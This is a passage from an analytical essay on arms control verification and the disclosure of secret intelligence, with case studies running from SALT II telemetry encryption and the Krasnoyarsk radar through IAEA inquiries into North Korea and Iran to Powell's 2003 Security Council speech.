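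Rowny and the documents can both be right, because they describe different refusals. Rowny complained that the treaty limited so few features of a missile, and the Soviets did resist adding more. But once the text was settled, the Americans would not say which data it protected.

American officials objected without giving a list, by pointing to an example. On 23 December 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met Gromyko in Geneva. Vance (1978), in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, reported telling him that the Soviet practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" him and said he would recommend the modified language to the Politburo. From the example, Moscow could tell that one test had gone too far, but not which of its channels had mattered.

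It was a weak precedent, since silence is not agreement. The Soviets encrypted data again in a December test of their largest missile, and the United States warned them to stop. The press report *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* says some American officials thought the provision Gromyko had accepted was ambiguous.

In the commission, the Americans later asked Moscow to return to the encryption practices it had used when the two countries signed SALT II in June 1979. This let them demand a clear standard without explaining how they read the data, although it implied that they had been able to monitor the missiles adequately at that level of encryption. By then, the Soviets had less reason to agree. They encrypted much more from about 1981, and their commissioner said that neither side had strict obligations under a treaty the United States had not ratified. Ralph Earle, the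 last chief American negotiator of SALT II, also thought the Soviets had increased encryption once Washington made clear that it would not ratify.

The encryption was heaviest on the SS-25, a missile the United States accused the Soviets of developing in violation of SALT II. The treaty allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and the Soviets had already declared a different one. They said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, which would be legal if its size, launch weight and throw-weight were within 5 per cent of the old missile's. American officials estimated that its throw-weight was 50 per cent greater. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that they had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

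He was asking people to believe that both American estimates were wrong by about 18 per cent, in opposite directions, which is what it would take to bring a ratio of 1.5 down to 1.05. Outsiders could not judge whether errors that large were likely, because the data and the methods were secret. In 1986 President Reagan cited the SS-25 and the encryption when he announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's limits.

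The next treaty, START, took a different approach. Signed in 1991 to reduce long-range weapons, it banned almost all telemetry encryption and required each side to hand over recordings of its test flights, so neither side had to say which channels it needed. During the negotiations, in November 1990, White House staff had asked which telemetry parameters American intelligence would want the treaty to specify. The reply in the National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990) again avoided such a list as far as it could. It recommended that the Soviets at least keep their current signal power and characteristics, and that the two sides exchange tapes.

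### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. Radars take years to build, so the rule gave each side early notice if the other was preparing such a defence.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 2,300 miles from Moscow and far from any border it faced. That August a conservative analyst complained in the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) that the administration had been "strangely silent" about new photographic evidence of a violation. The administration did not make the charge public until January 1984. In 1985 it told Congress that the radar's siting, orientation and capability broke the treaty.

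Private talks in Geneva made no progress. The Soviets insisted that the radar would track objects in space and that nobody could judge it before it was working. They said that stopping construction or dismantling the radar was "out of the question". By the autumn of 1985 every American agency agreed that the delegation should repeat the president's findings and avoid technical discussion of the space-tracking claim. The American commissioner could drop the subject for the session if the Soviets offered nothing new. Meanwhile, the Soviets accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars, including by modernising those at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England.

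Soviet officials knew their explanation was false. Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He also said in the note, which George Washington University has published, that the Americans had heard many explanations about space and disputed them.

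The American case needed only the radar's type, its location and the direction it faced. A satellite photograph could establish all three, and the Soviets could not move or hide the building. Disclosing its location therefore did very little harm to American intelligence, and it let others look for themselves. In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed a picture from a Swedish company that sold satellite images, and the picture appeared to confirm the charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

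Three Democratic members of Congress visited the site that September with four staff members and two scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) describes a four-hour tour in which they took about 1,000 photographs and collected concrete samples. They found that the radar was shoddily built, at least two years from completion, and unprotected against a nuclear blast. They concluded that it was not a violation "at this time" and would probably never serve in a missile defence. The State Department rejected their conclusion and suggested that the visit may have been propaganda.

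The visitors learned a good deal about what the radar could do, but this did not answer the charge about its location. The concrete was useful evidence against the more alarming American claim, that the radar would direct missile interceptors. Katayev's note also describes the radar as covering a gap in the north-east against incoming missiles, which would make it an early-warning radar in a forbidden place. The administration was right about the violation and probably wrong about part of the radar's purpose, and more access helped to separate the two questions.

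By then the Soviets had stopped building, and they later offered to dismantle the radar in return for American concessions. Washington refused to make concessions to end a violation. Congress agreed that the radar was a violation, by votes of 93 to 2 in the Senate and 416 to 0 in the House, according to a presidential report held by the Reagan Library (1987).

In July 1988 Reagan's advisers debated whether to call the radar a "material breach", the legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend a treaty. The national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent him the arguments in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. Twenty senators wanted the declaration, and some officials thought that if the administration wouldn't declare a breach in so clear a case, it never would. Others pointed out that no agency wanted to suspend any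 part of the treaty, so declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. Both options in the paper included telling Moscow that there would be no START treaty until it resolved the matter.

In the autumn of 1989, six years after the radar's discovery, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it without conditions and admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (Fisher, 1989) listed the radar among several things that Moscow had suddenly begun to admit after long denials. Publicity probably helped, since the private complaint alone had failed. The public charge kept the issue alive and made it hard for Washington to trade away. But Mikhail Gorbachev's government also wanted START and had given up many older Soviet positions. Nothing suggests that better pictures would have brought the admission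 sooner, because the people denying the violation already knew about it.

### The missile without a name

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, and Russia inherited the Soviet obligations.

The United States first raised a suspected Russian violation of the INF Treaty in private in 2013. In July 2014 it announced publicly that Russia had tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile, but did not name the missile or say when or where the tests were held. Russia denied it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate* (2019) reports that the two sides discussed the issue at the treaty's Special Verification Commission in November 2016 and made no progress. A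 second meeting followed in December 2017.

On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, a White House official, identified the missile in a speech as the 9M729, according to *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*, a news item from the research institute CSIS. Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, said in a press briefing that Russia had not acknowledged the missile's existence until the United States published its name, according to his office's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Russia then maintained that the missile existed but could not fly far enough to break the treaty.

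Coats gave that briefing on 30 November 2018 and explained how, in the American view, Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty let a country test a missile from a fixed launcher on land to more than 500 kilometres if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 that way, over long distances, and then tested it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each flight looked permissible alone, but together they showed that the missile could fly a forbidden distance and be fired from a mobile launcher. Russia was also testing legal cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it expected those tests to provide cover.

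To make that case, the accuser has to show that both sets of tests used the same missile. That is harder than showing that a radar stands in Siberia, and the proof presumably rests on flight observations that would reveal to Russia what American sensors had recorded. Coats said Moscow repeatedly demanded more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. The Soviets had asked a similar question about telemetry channels. An accused government can always ask to see the evidence, and the request is reasonable whether the government is innocent or trying to identify the source.

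Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, set out Russia's denial and counter-charges a few days before Coats spoke. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) lists the counter-charges, which concerned American armed drones, the target missiles used in missile defence tests, and land-based launchers of a type that American warships used for cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russian officers showed reporters a container for the 9M729 and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, but displaying the container could not prove that figure.

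Allied support grew as the United States shared more detail. In July 2018 NATO leaders called a Russian violation the "most plausible assessment". Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reported that Coats would brief allied defence and intelligence officials in Brussels after his public statement. On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers declared that the 9M729 violated the treaty. The allies had another reason to show unity, because President Trump had announced in October that he would leave the treaty, and open disagreement would have suited Moscow.

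Naming the missile forced Russia to admit that it existed, and describing the tests helped the allies to commit themselves. Neither disclosure changed what Russia was doing. The United States suspended its treaty obligations in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

The long delay had drawbacks. Coats said that Russia had finished its flight tests by 2015 and had several battalions of the missile by late 2018. Publishing the test method in 2014 would have been too late to prevent most of the testing, but it might have united the allies before the missiles were in the field, and before Trump's decision to leave the treaty made the evidence look like a justification for leaving. It is also unclear how much the delay protected the source. Coats said the United States had already given Russia detailed information about the long-range flights. After that, keeping the information from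 the European public did little to protect the source, although a public statement might still have led reporters and other governments to press for more.

### Can publicity damage the rules?

Carnegie and Carson argue that publishing a violation may not help the treaty even if it exposes no sources, because news of cheating can lead other states to cheat too. They support the argument with a formal model.

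A simplified version of the model treats every violation as equally bad. Let q be the chance that exposure makes the violator stop. Let r be the chance that, if the violator carries on, another state breaks the rules in response. Exposure then prevents q violations on average and causes (1 − q) × r new ones, so it helps when

q > (1 − q) × r.

If q is 0.2 and r is 0.5, exposure prevents 0.2 violations and causes 0.4, so silence is better. If r is close to zero, exposure helps even if q is small.

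Krasnoyarsk fits the second case. The ABM Treaty had only two parties, and no other country was likely to build a radar in the wrong place because the Soviets had. The state most likely to respond was the United States, which already knew about the radar. The same is true of the 9M729. The United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile in August 2019, weeks after the INF Treaty ended, but its leaders had known about the Russian missile before it was made public. The model works best for a treaty with many members, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where most governments know less than the accuser.

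The timing also suggests that publicity did not cause the violations. Soviet encryption rose sharply around 1981 and construction at Krasnoyarsk was under way by 1983, but the first public findings came in 1984. Coats dated the start of Russia's missile programme to about the mid-2000s, years before anyone publicly accused Russia.

Publicity could still make violations harder to settle. *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the Geneva commission, argues that public allegations of cheating during Reagan's first term limited the commission's ability to resolve them. This fits Buchheim's view of Soviet pride and the stiff exchanges over Krasnoyarsk. But the administration was also using the commission less and distrusted the agreements it served, so the allegations may have been as much a symptom of the commission's decline as a cause of it. Public findings also gave leaders in the accusing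 country a reason to abandon a treaty they disliked, as Reagan did with the SALT II limits.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that if members know the best-informed state sometimes hides violations, they may suspect cheating even when there is none. Something similar happened with the American public in the 1970s. In an article, former defense secretary Melvin Laird accused the Soviets of repeated and flagrant violations. Percy said that *Reader's Digest* had sold 25 million copies with an earlier article by Laird. Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts considerably, but he gave his reasons in a closed hearing, and much of the record that would have supported them was still secret when the Senate was considering SALT II.

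## Can international inspectors act on secret evidence?

Most of the roughly 190 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have no reconnaissance satellites or codebreakers. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept "safeguards", the accounts and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. A state that discovers a breach can give the agency its evidence in confidence, and the agency can then look for its own proof to show everyone else.

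### From a tip to a finding

In the agency's first three decades, inspectors checked the uranium and plutonium that governments declared and seldom looked elsewhere. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. In *Intel Inside*, a *Foreign Policy* essay, Hibbs (2012) traces the agency's growing use of outside information to that discovery. In February 1992 its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, reaffirmed the agency's right to demand a "special inspection" of places a state had not declared.

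Governments pass tips to the IAEA informally. Arms Control Law's *Rauf and Kelley on the PMD Report and the IAEA Intel Problem* (2015) reproduces the conclusions of Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, two former agency officials. They write that a government usually gives its material to an assistant in the director general's office or to the head of safeguards, or briefs agency staff behind closed doors at its embassy. The government has often sanitised the material first. Hibbs notes that a state will degrade a photograph before sharing it, which makes the picture harder to authenticate.

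Agency analysts compare the tip with what they already hold, such as the state's declarations, inspectors' notes, trade records and commercial satellite pictures. They also compare it with laboratory tests of cotton cloths that inspectors have wiped over surfaces, which can reveal particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. In *Information Credibility*, an interview recorded by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, an agency veteran called a "coherent picture" the only key to judging what a member state provides. He credited the agency's strength in 2002, when it was assessing claims about Iraq, to how deeply it knew the country.

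If the tip holds up, the agency asks the accused state to explain, and it need not name the accuser. It can also ask to visit. In states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 extension of the inspection rules, inspectors can visit many undeclared places at short notice. Elsewhere the agency may have to request a special inspection, and it cannot force its way in. The director general reports the outcome to the Board, which can find the state in noncompliance and refer it to the UN Security Council.

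As it investigates, the agency can replace secret evidence with evidence it is free to show. Suppose an informant reports that a warehouse once held uranium. If inspectors find uranium dust on the floor, nobody can trace the dust back to the informant. But the request to visit shows the accused state that somebody knew which warehouse to ask about.

### Testing the theory

Carnegie and Carson argue that this arrangement solves much of the disclosure dilemma. They think an international organisation does more good by keeping sensitive information secret than by spreading it among its members, the role scholars had usually valued. The organisation has to be able to protect what a member gives it, and the other members have to believe that its experts judge evidence without bias. It can then vouch for a conclusion even though most members never see the evidence.

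In the earlier numerical example, publishing the evidence was worth 6 and a private briefing 16. Suppose that a tip to inspectors raises the chance of correction by 0.28, almost as much as publication, because they can confirm the charge in front of every member. The expected gain is 28 and the source is worth 40, so the tip beats the briefing as long as the risk of losing the source stays below 0.3. An agency that occasionally leaks can therefore still be the best choice. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members used the systems anyway because most other states could not get in.

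Carnegie and Carson use the theory to predict that states will give an organisation more intelligence, especially about their rivals, the better it protects secrets. They also predict that fewer members will cheat as they come to expect the organisation to catch cheats.

Carnegie and Carson's 2019 article tests both predictions on the IAEA, which strengthened its handling of confidential information after the Cold War. They compared the periods before and after the change, using a new record of intelligence disclosures to the agency and the full set of known proliferation cases. They found that stronger protection led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. They drew on declassified papers from the CIA and the U.S. National Archives, collections at the National Security Archive and the Wilson Center, and the agency's own documents. Their book includes country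 histories ranging from Algeria to Taiwan.

The first result is more convincing. It matches the reason officials gave at the time for withholding intelligence, and the records probably understate it, since governments are less likely to have declassified recent disclosures than old ones. The same pattern appears at the Yugoslavia tribunal, which makes coincidence less likely. The United States had resisted giving the tribunal classified evidence, but Carnegie and Carson report that American officials shared more once the prosecutor could protect it better, and their disclosures helped indict Slobodan Milošević.

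Even so, the agency changed its rules at about the time the Soviet Union collapsed, and Carnegie and Carson treat the end of the Cold War as a rival explanation. The discovery in Iraq also pushed the agency towards reform and frightened governments into sharing more. Carnegie and Carson compare American allies with other states, which helps, because a general rise in openness should have affected both. But in the 1990s the United States had its own reasons to focus on states such as Iraq, Iran and North Korea, none of which were allies.

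The fall in suspected facilities has other possible causes. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their weapons work around 1990, largely because their governments and security had changed. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme. The count can also fall because states have learned to hide their sites. Better secrecy in Vienna may have deterred some cheating, but the before-and-after comparison cannot show how much.

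### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. It told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, once, in 1990. The inspectors took samples at the plant where it had done this, and the chemistry of the samples allowed them to check the date.

Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After t years

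americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1.

Two years after separation the ratio is about 10 per cent, and after three years about 16 per cent. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, the ratio in every sample from 1992 should have been about 10 per cent. The samples were of several different ages, which suggested that it had also separated plutonium in 1989 and 1991. The IAEA concluded that North Korea probably had plutonium it had not declared.

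Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, and American satellite pictures showed two places where North Korea might have buried it. The agency asked to see both, and North Korea refused, calling them military sites. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the director general, formally requested a special inspection. Later that month the United States let his staff show the secret pictures to the Board in a closed briefing. A former agency official, interviewed by PNNL, recalled that the governors saw a waste area, then the same ground after the North Koreans had covered it with earth and planted trees. He said that was enough for the Board to support the inspection.

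The pictures could persuade the governors because they only had to show that these two sites were worth inspecting. The agency's own samples had already shown that North Korea's declaration was wrong, and anyone could see from the pictures that somebody had planted trees on a waste dump. The disclosure did Washington little harm, because whoever planted the trees already expected satellites to pass over and could learn from the briefing mainly that one had photographed the site before it was hidden. Rauf and Kelley, writing in 2015, knew of no later occasion when the agency had shown such pictures to the Board.

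North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in noncompliance, and the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* informed all members that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted nothing. A week later Blix offered to discuss how to protect any military aspects of the two sites during an inspection. On 11 May, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear organisation.

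The agency turned secret evidence into a formal finding in seven weeks, but it never inspected the two sites. The United States negotiated a freeze of the plutonium programme in 1994. North Korea left the treaty for good in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Better evidence would hardly have changed the outcome, since almost no government on the Board doubted the evidence it had.

### Iran's "alleged studies"

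In 2004 American intelligence obtained files that had supposedly come from a stolen Iranian computer. Truthout's *Evidence of Iran Nuclear Weapons Program May Be Fraudulent*, which casts doubt on their authenticity, describes reports on explosives tests for what looked like a detonator, and drawings that appear to show a missile re-entry vehicle altered to hold a nuclear weapon. Washington shared the files with the IAEA, which called the work they described the "alleged studies".

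The agency had no dust to test this time. Someone can draw a warhead or calculate the timing of a detonator without handling nuclear material, so the case depended largely on whether the papers were genuine. In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a plan for settling old questions, under which the agency would give Iran access to the documents and Iran would assess them once it had received them all. But the agency had much of the material only in electronic form, and the governments that supplied it had not authorised the agency to hand over copies. Officials could show Iran some items in meetings but had to describe or withhold others.

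In October 2008 Iran complained to the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had received no authenticated document, and asked how a state could prove its innocence without the originals. It said that the papers lacked classification seals and contradicted each other, and that a forger would use real names to make them convincing. Its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote the following year that Washington had not handed over originals because it had only forgeries, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*.

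Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, asked member states to let him share more information. In August 2009 he reported to the Board that the limits some of them had set on sharing were making detailed discussions with Iran more difficult. The agency defended the documents, saying they appeared to come "from multiple sources over different periods of time" and were detailed and generally consistent. IPS's *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) accused the agency of making little effort to check whether they were authentic.

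A May 2003 letter concerning Kimia Maadan, an Iranian company, shows how the lack of original documents limits inspectors. The agency's copy had handwritten notes that referred to the re-entry vehicle studies. In January 2008 Iran produced a copy without the notes, and Olli Heinonen, the head of safeguards, told member states that the two were otherwise identical, Common Dreams (2008) reported. An Iranian official may have written on one copy and filed another, or a forger may have obtained a genuine letter and added the incriminating notes. An examiner could have studied the ink and handwriting on the original, but can learn much less from a scan.

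Consistency was weaker evidence than the agency's wording suggested, because several sources can pass on material from one origin, and a careful forger avoids contradictions. The agency's case became stronger when it found other evidence. In November 2011 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, published a long annex that drew on intelligence from more than ten member states as well as the agency's own interviews and procurement records. It included information that a former scientist in the Soviet nuclear weapons complex had worked in Iran. Hibbs called publication a calculated risk. Russia protested and began describing the agency's approach as "intelligence-driven".

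The agency's secrecy also cannot stop the supplier from using its own copy. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph of nuclear weapon yield calculations, which it said came from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. From what he heard in Vienna, Hibbs thought the agency had probably already seen the graph and had been debating whether it was genuine. Amano refused to confirm or deny it. The leak made him look like part of a campaign he did not control.

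The dispute over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, exposed a different weakness. A member state had told the agency that Iran might have built a large steel chamber there for explosives tests. Butt (2013), in *Pretty in Pink*, objected that the agency would not share this information even with Iran. Yet the agency had to name the building to ask for access, which showed Iran what to clean, and it had no way to get there first. Iran refused access for more than three years. Commercial satellite pictures showed Iranian crews demolishing structures, removing soil and laying asphalt. When the agency obtained samples in 2015, it found no chamber and only two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove anything. It reported that the crews' work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

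The agency issued its final assessment in December 2015. According to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4*, it found that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities until 2009, but that none had gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain technical skills. The conclusion was more cautious than some of Iran's accusers wanted, and Iran denied even these findings. The Board closed the file the same month as part of carrying out the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

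### From the archive to the 2025 finding

Israel reopened the question in 2018 by publicizing intelligence about Iran's nuclear program. According to FDD (2019), an American research group that opposed the 2015 nuclear agreement, Israel's intelligence service learned that Iran was moving old nuclear weapons files to a warehouse in an ordinary commercial district and began watching the transfers in early 2016. Israeli agents stole a large part of the files in January 2018, and Israel announced the theft that April. In September it publicly identified another warehouse, at Turquzabad near Tehran, where it said Iran had stored nuclear equipment and material.

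Iran had been clearing out the Turquzabad warehouse for months, but inspectors who took samples there in February 2019 still found particles of processed uranium. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two more places. Iran refused, and Russia objected to the agency prioritizing the matter (Hibbs 2020). On 19 June the Board voted to call on Iran to provide access. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, noted that the Board had not adopted a safeguards resolution by vote in almost ten years. Iran let inspectors in later that summer, and they found uranium particles at both places.

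This case largely followed the route Carnegie and Carson describe. A secret operation supplied leads, and the agency then obtained physical evidence from its own laboratories. Calling the documents forgeries was no longer an adequate answer, though Iran continued to do so. IRNA (2024), Iran's state news service, carried a statement that the agency relied on "unauthentic documents" from Israel. Iran also suggested that saboteurs had planted the uranium, and gave the agency documents to support this, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran claims Israeli documents expose interference in nuclear talks and European complicity*. The agency did not accept the explanation. Sabotage is hard to rule out, but there is reason to doubt it, because somebody would have had to plant matching evidence at several guarded or abandoned places.

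On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The resolution concerned undeclared work from about two decades earlier. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* lists its demands, including a credible explanation of the particles, the present location of the material and equipment, and access for sampling. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and the United States joined later that month by bombing enrichment sites.

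Iran accused the agency of helping Israel. The day before the attack, its state broadcaster Press TV published documents that it said showed the agency passing the names of Iranian nuclear scientists to Israeli intelligence, which later killed some of them. ScheerPost's *Spies of Empire* (2025), a sharply anti-Israeli article, repeats the charge. The documents came from Iran's intelligence ministry, so they call for caution, and Israel had other ways to learn the names. The Security Council had named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the best known of the scientists killed, on a published sanctions list in 2007, and the stolen archive covered the people who had done the work. None of this disproves the charge. An agency that asks to interview scientists must keep lists of them, and their government cannot easily check who else has seen the lists.

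Secrets also seem to have passed from the agency to a state it was investigating. OODA Loop's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* (2022) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Iran had obtained confidential agency records years earlier and circulated them among senior officials, who used them to prepare cover stories and falsify documents. In the numerical example, a leak to the accused state is worse than an ordinary leak because that state is best placed to find the source.

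After the war Iran suspended cooperation and kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. It had been cutting back the monitoring agreed in 2015 since February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, judged that the strikes had seriously damaged international verification as well as Iran's programme. In February 2026 the IAEA could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. *IAEA blind to Iran's nuclear stockpile after war cuts off access* (2026), which relays an Associated Press account of a confidential agency report, adds that the agency could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching at the affected sites.

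### Fairness to the accused

States that hold intelligence choose what to pass on. Carnegie and Carson accept that this gives those states a subtle form of influence, because governments report rivals and protect friends. In 1975, for example, Washington protected South Korea by dealing with it privately. A selective tip may still be true, but the agency has few inspectors, and tips help decide where they go. One remedy would be to let the agency collect its own intelligence, an idea the Washington Institute, an American research group, has discussed. Carnegie and Carson doubt that governments would agree, because each would fear becoming a target.

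A tip may also be false, or its supplier may be using the inspectors to spy. The agency has a fairly good record of spotting false tips. ElBaradei, for example, rejected some of the American claims about Iraq before the 2003 war. The risk of spying is harder to manage. Rauf and Kelley warn that the agency must not become a "feedback loop" for intelligence services. If inspectors visit a building on a government's advice and report what they found, that government learns whether its informant was right, and perhaps where to attack. The concern has a basis, since the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping in the 1990s.

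States with no nuclear secrets share some of these worries. In 2013 Amano described a plan to tailor inspections to everything known about each country, which provoked a "decidedly vitriolic response", according to Rockwood in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Soltanieh had already told the Board that Western countries wanted "intelligence-driven safeguards" to intrude on the national security of developing countries. Amano had to explain the plan in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

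Rauf and Kelley propose that the accuser give its evidence to the director general, who would share it with the Board. The Board would then hear both states before deciding what to do. Iran had asked for something similar in 2013. Their models are the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose council can block a challenge inspection requested by a member, and the nuclear test ban organisation, whose council would have to authorise an inspection.

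These models are less proven than they look. No member requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years, and the test ban treaty has never entered into force. A state that must show its evidence to the state it accuses still has to choose between exposing its sources and staying silent, and it will often stay silent. Acton accepts that sharing intelligence puts both the national agency and the inspectors at risk, but he thinks verification cannot work without it and wants it to become more common. Iraq before 1991 best supports his view, because inspectors there checked what the government declared and missed the rest.

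The two positions are closer if the agency may use secret evidence to decide where to look but not who is guilty. Iran could dispute the uranium particles by taking its own samples or offering another explanation, without learning who had named the site, but it could not properly dispute a scan of a letter it was not allowed to keep. This rule would have hindered the agency little in North Korea, where most of the case rested on the inspectors' samples. It would have left the agency unable to conclude much about the alleged studies, because people can do that kind of work on paper and computers, without leaving particles for inspectors to collect.

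## Why should anyone believe evidence that has been edited for secrecy?

Inspectors can sometimes turn a secret tip into evidence that everyone can examine. A government that instead takes its accusation straight to the public usually edits out details that outsiders would need to check the claim, such as the informant's name or the full set of photographs.

Evidence should change a listener's mind only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the charge is true than if it is false. The statement "several sources tell us that they moved the weapons" is weak evidence by this measure, because a government that is honestly mistaken would say the same thing as one that is right. The listener can judge the charge only by how much they trust the speaker. In 1972 Sherman Kent concluded that people had believed the Cuban photographs of 1962 mostly because they trusted whoever explained them.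 In 2003 the United States again relied on a presenter whom many people trusted, and most of his case was wrong.

### Powell at the Security Council

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He accused Iraq of violating the Council's own resolutions, not an arms control treaty. Resolution 1441, passed unanimously three months earlier, had given Iraq a last chance to disarm, and Powell argued that a false declaration and a failure to cooperate had put it in further "material breach". He assured the members that solid sources backed every statement, according to the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003). George Tenet, the CIA director, sat directly behind him, which PBS later described as an apparent sign of support.

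Powell played three recordings of Iraqi officers talking. In one, from the day before inspections resumed in November 2002, two officers discuss a "modified vehicle" and one says his unit has "evacuated everything". In another, from 30 January, headquarters tells an officer to clear scrap areas in case they contain forbidden ammunition, and then to destroy the message. In the last, a commander orders another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions.

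Iraq could learn from the tapes which conversations the Americans had overheard, though this probably mattered little with an invasion six weeks away. The Council heard real voices but had to rely on Powell for the context. He mentioned that inspectors had found 12 empty chemical warheads on 16 January and that Iraq had promised on 20 January to search for more. An order on 30 January to look for forbidden ammunition is about as consistent with that promise as with a cover-up, although the instruction to destroy the message is harder to explain innocently. Powell also embellished his account of the last recording. He said, as if quoting the officer, "Stop talking about it. They are listening to us," but those words do not appear in the dialogue he had just read out.

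Powell conceded that the satellite pictures were hard for the average person to interpret, and for him too. At Taji, a munitions depot, he identified four of 15 bunkers as chemical stores because a security post and a "decontamination vehicle" stood nearby. A second picture, from 22 December, showed two of the bunkers with neither the post nor the vehicle as UN inspectors arrived. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*, State Department analysts had warned before the speech that a supposed decontamination vehicle at one site could be a water truck, which is commonly present when conventional explosives are moved. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq, told the Security Council on 14 February that the two Taji pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the activity could just as easily have been routine. An outside analyst with the whole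 series of pictures could have counted how often such trucks came and went on ordinary days.

The most alarming part of the speech depended on informants. Powell described mobile plants, built into trucks and railway cars, in which he said Iraq made germ weapons. He cited a chemical engineer who he said had supervised one of them, a civil engineer, a source "in a position to know" and a major who had defected. After the war, investigators found no such plants. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry, attributes virtually all the American information about them to the chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Almost a year before the speech, American intelligence had officially discredited another of Powell's sources, by later accounts the major, but nobody had withdrawn his report.

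Concealing the informants' identities also concealed how little their reports added to one another. Suppose an honest report is three times as likely to reach Washington if the plants exist as if they do not. Four independent reports would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, so a listener who began at even odds would become about 99 per cent confident that the plants exist, compared with 75 per cent after a single report. A report from a known fabricator should have no effect. Outsiders could have seen the difference without any names if they had known whether the reports were independent and whether anyone doubted them. A CIA representative who had met Curveball thought him highly unreliable, but the warning did not reach Powell.

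Engineers could have settled the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes more easily. Powell said most American experts believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and acknowledged that others thought they were for rockets. The WMD Commission found that the tubes had precisely the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Anyone with both sets of measurements could have seen that the dimensions matched.

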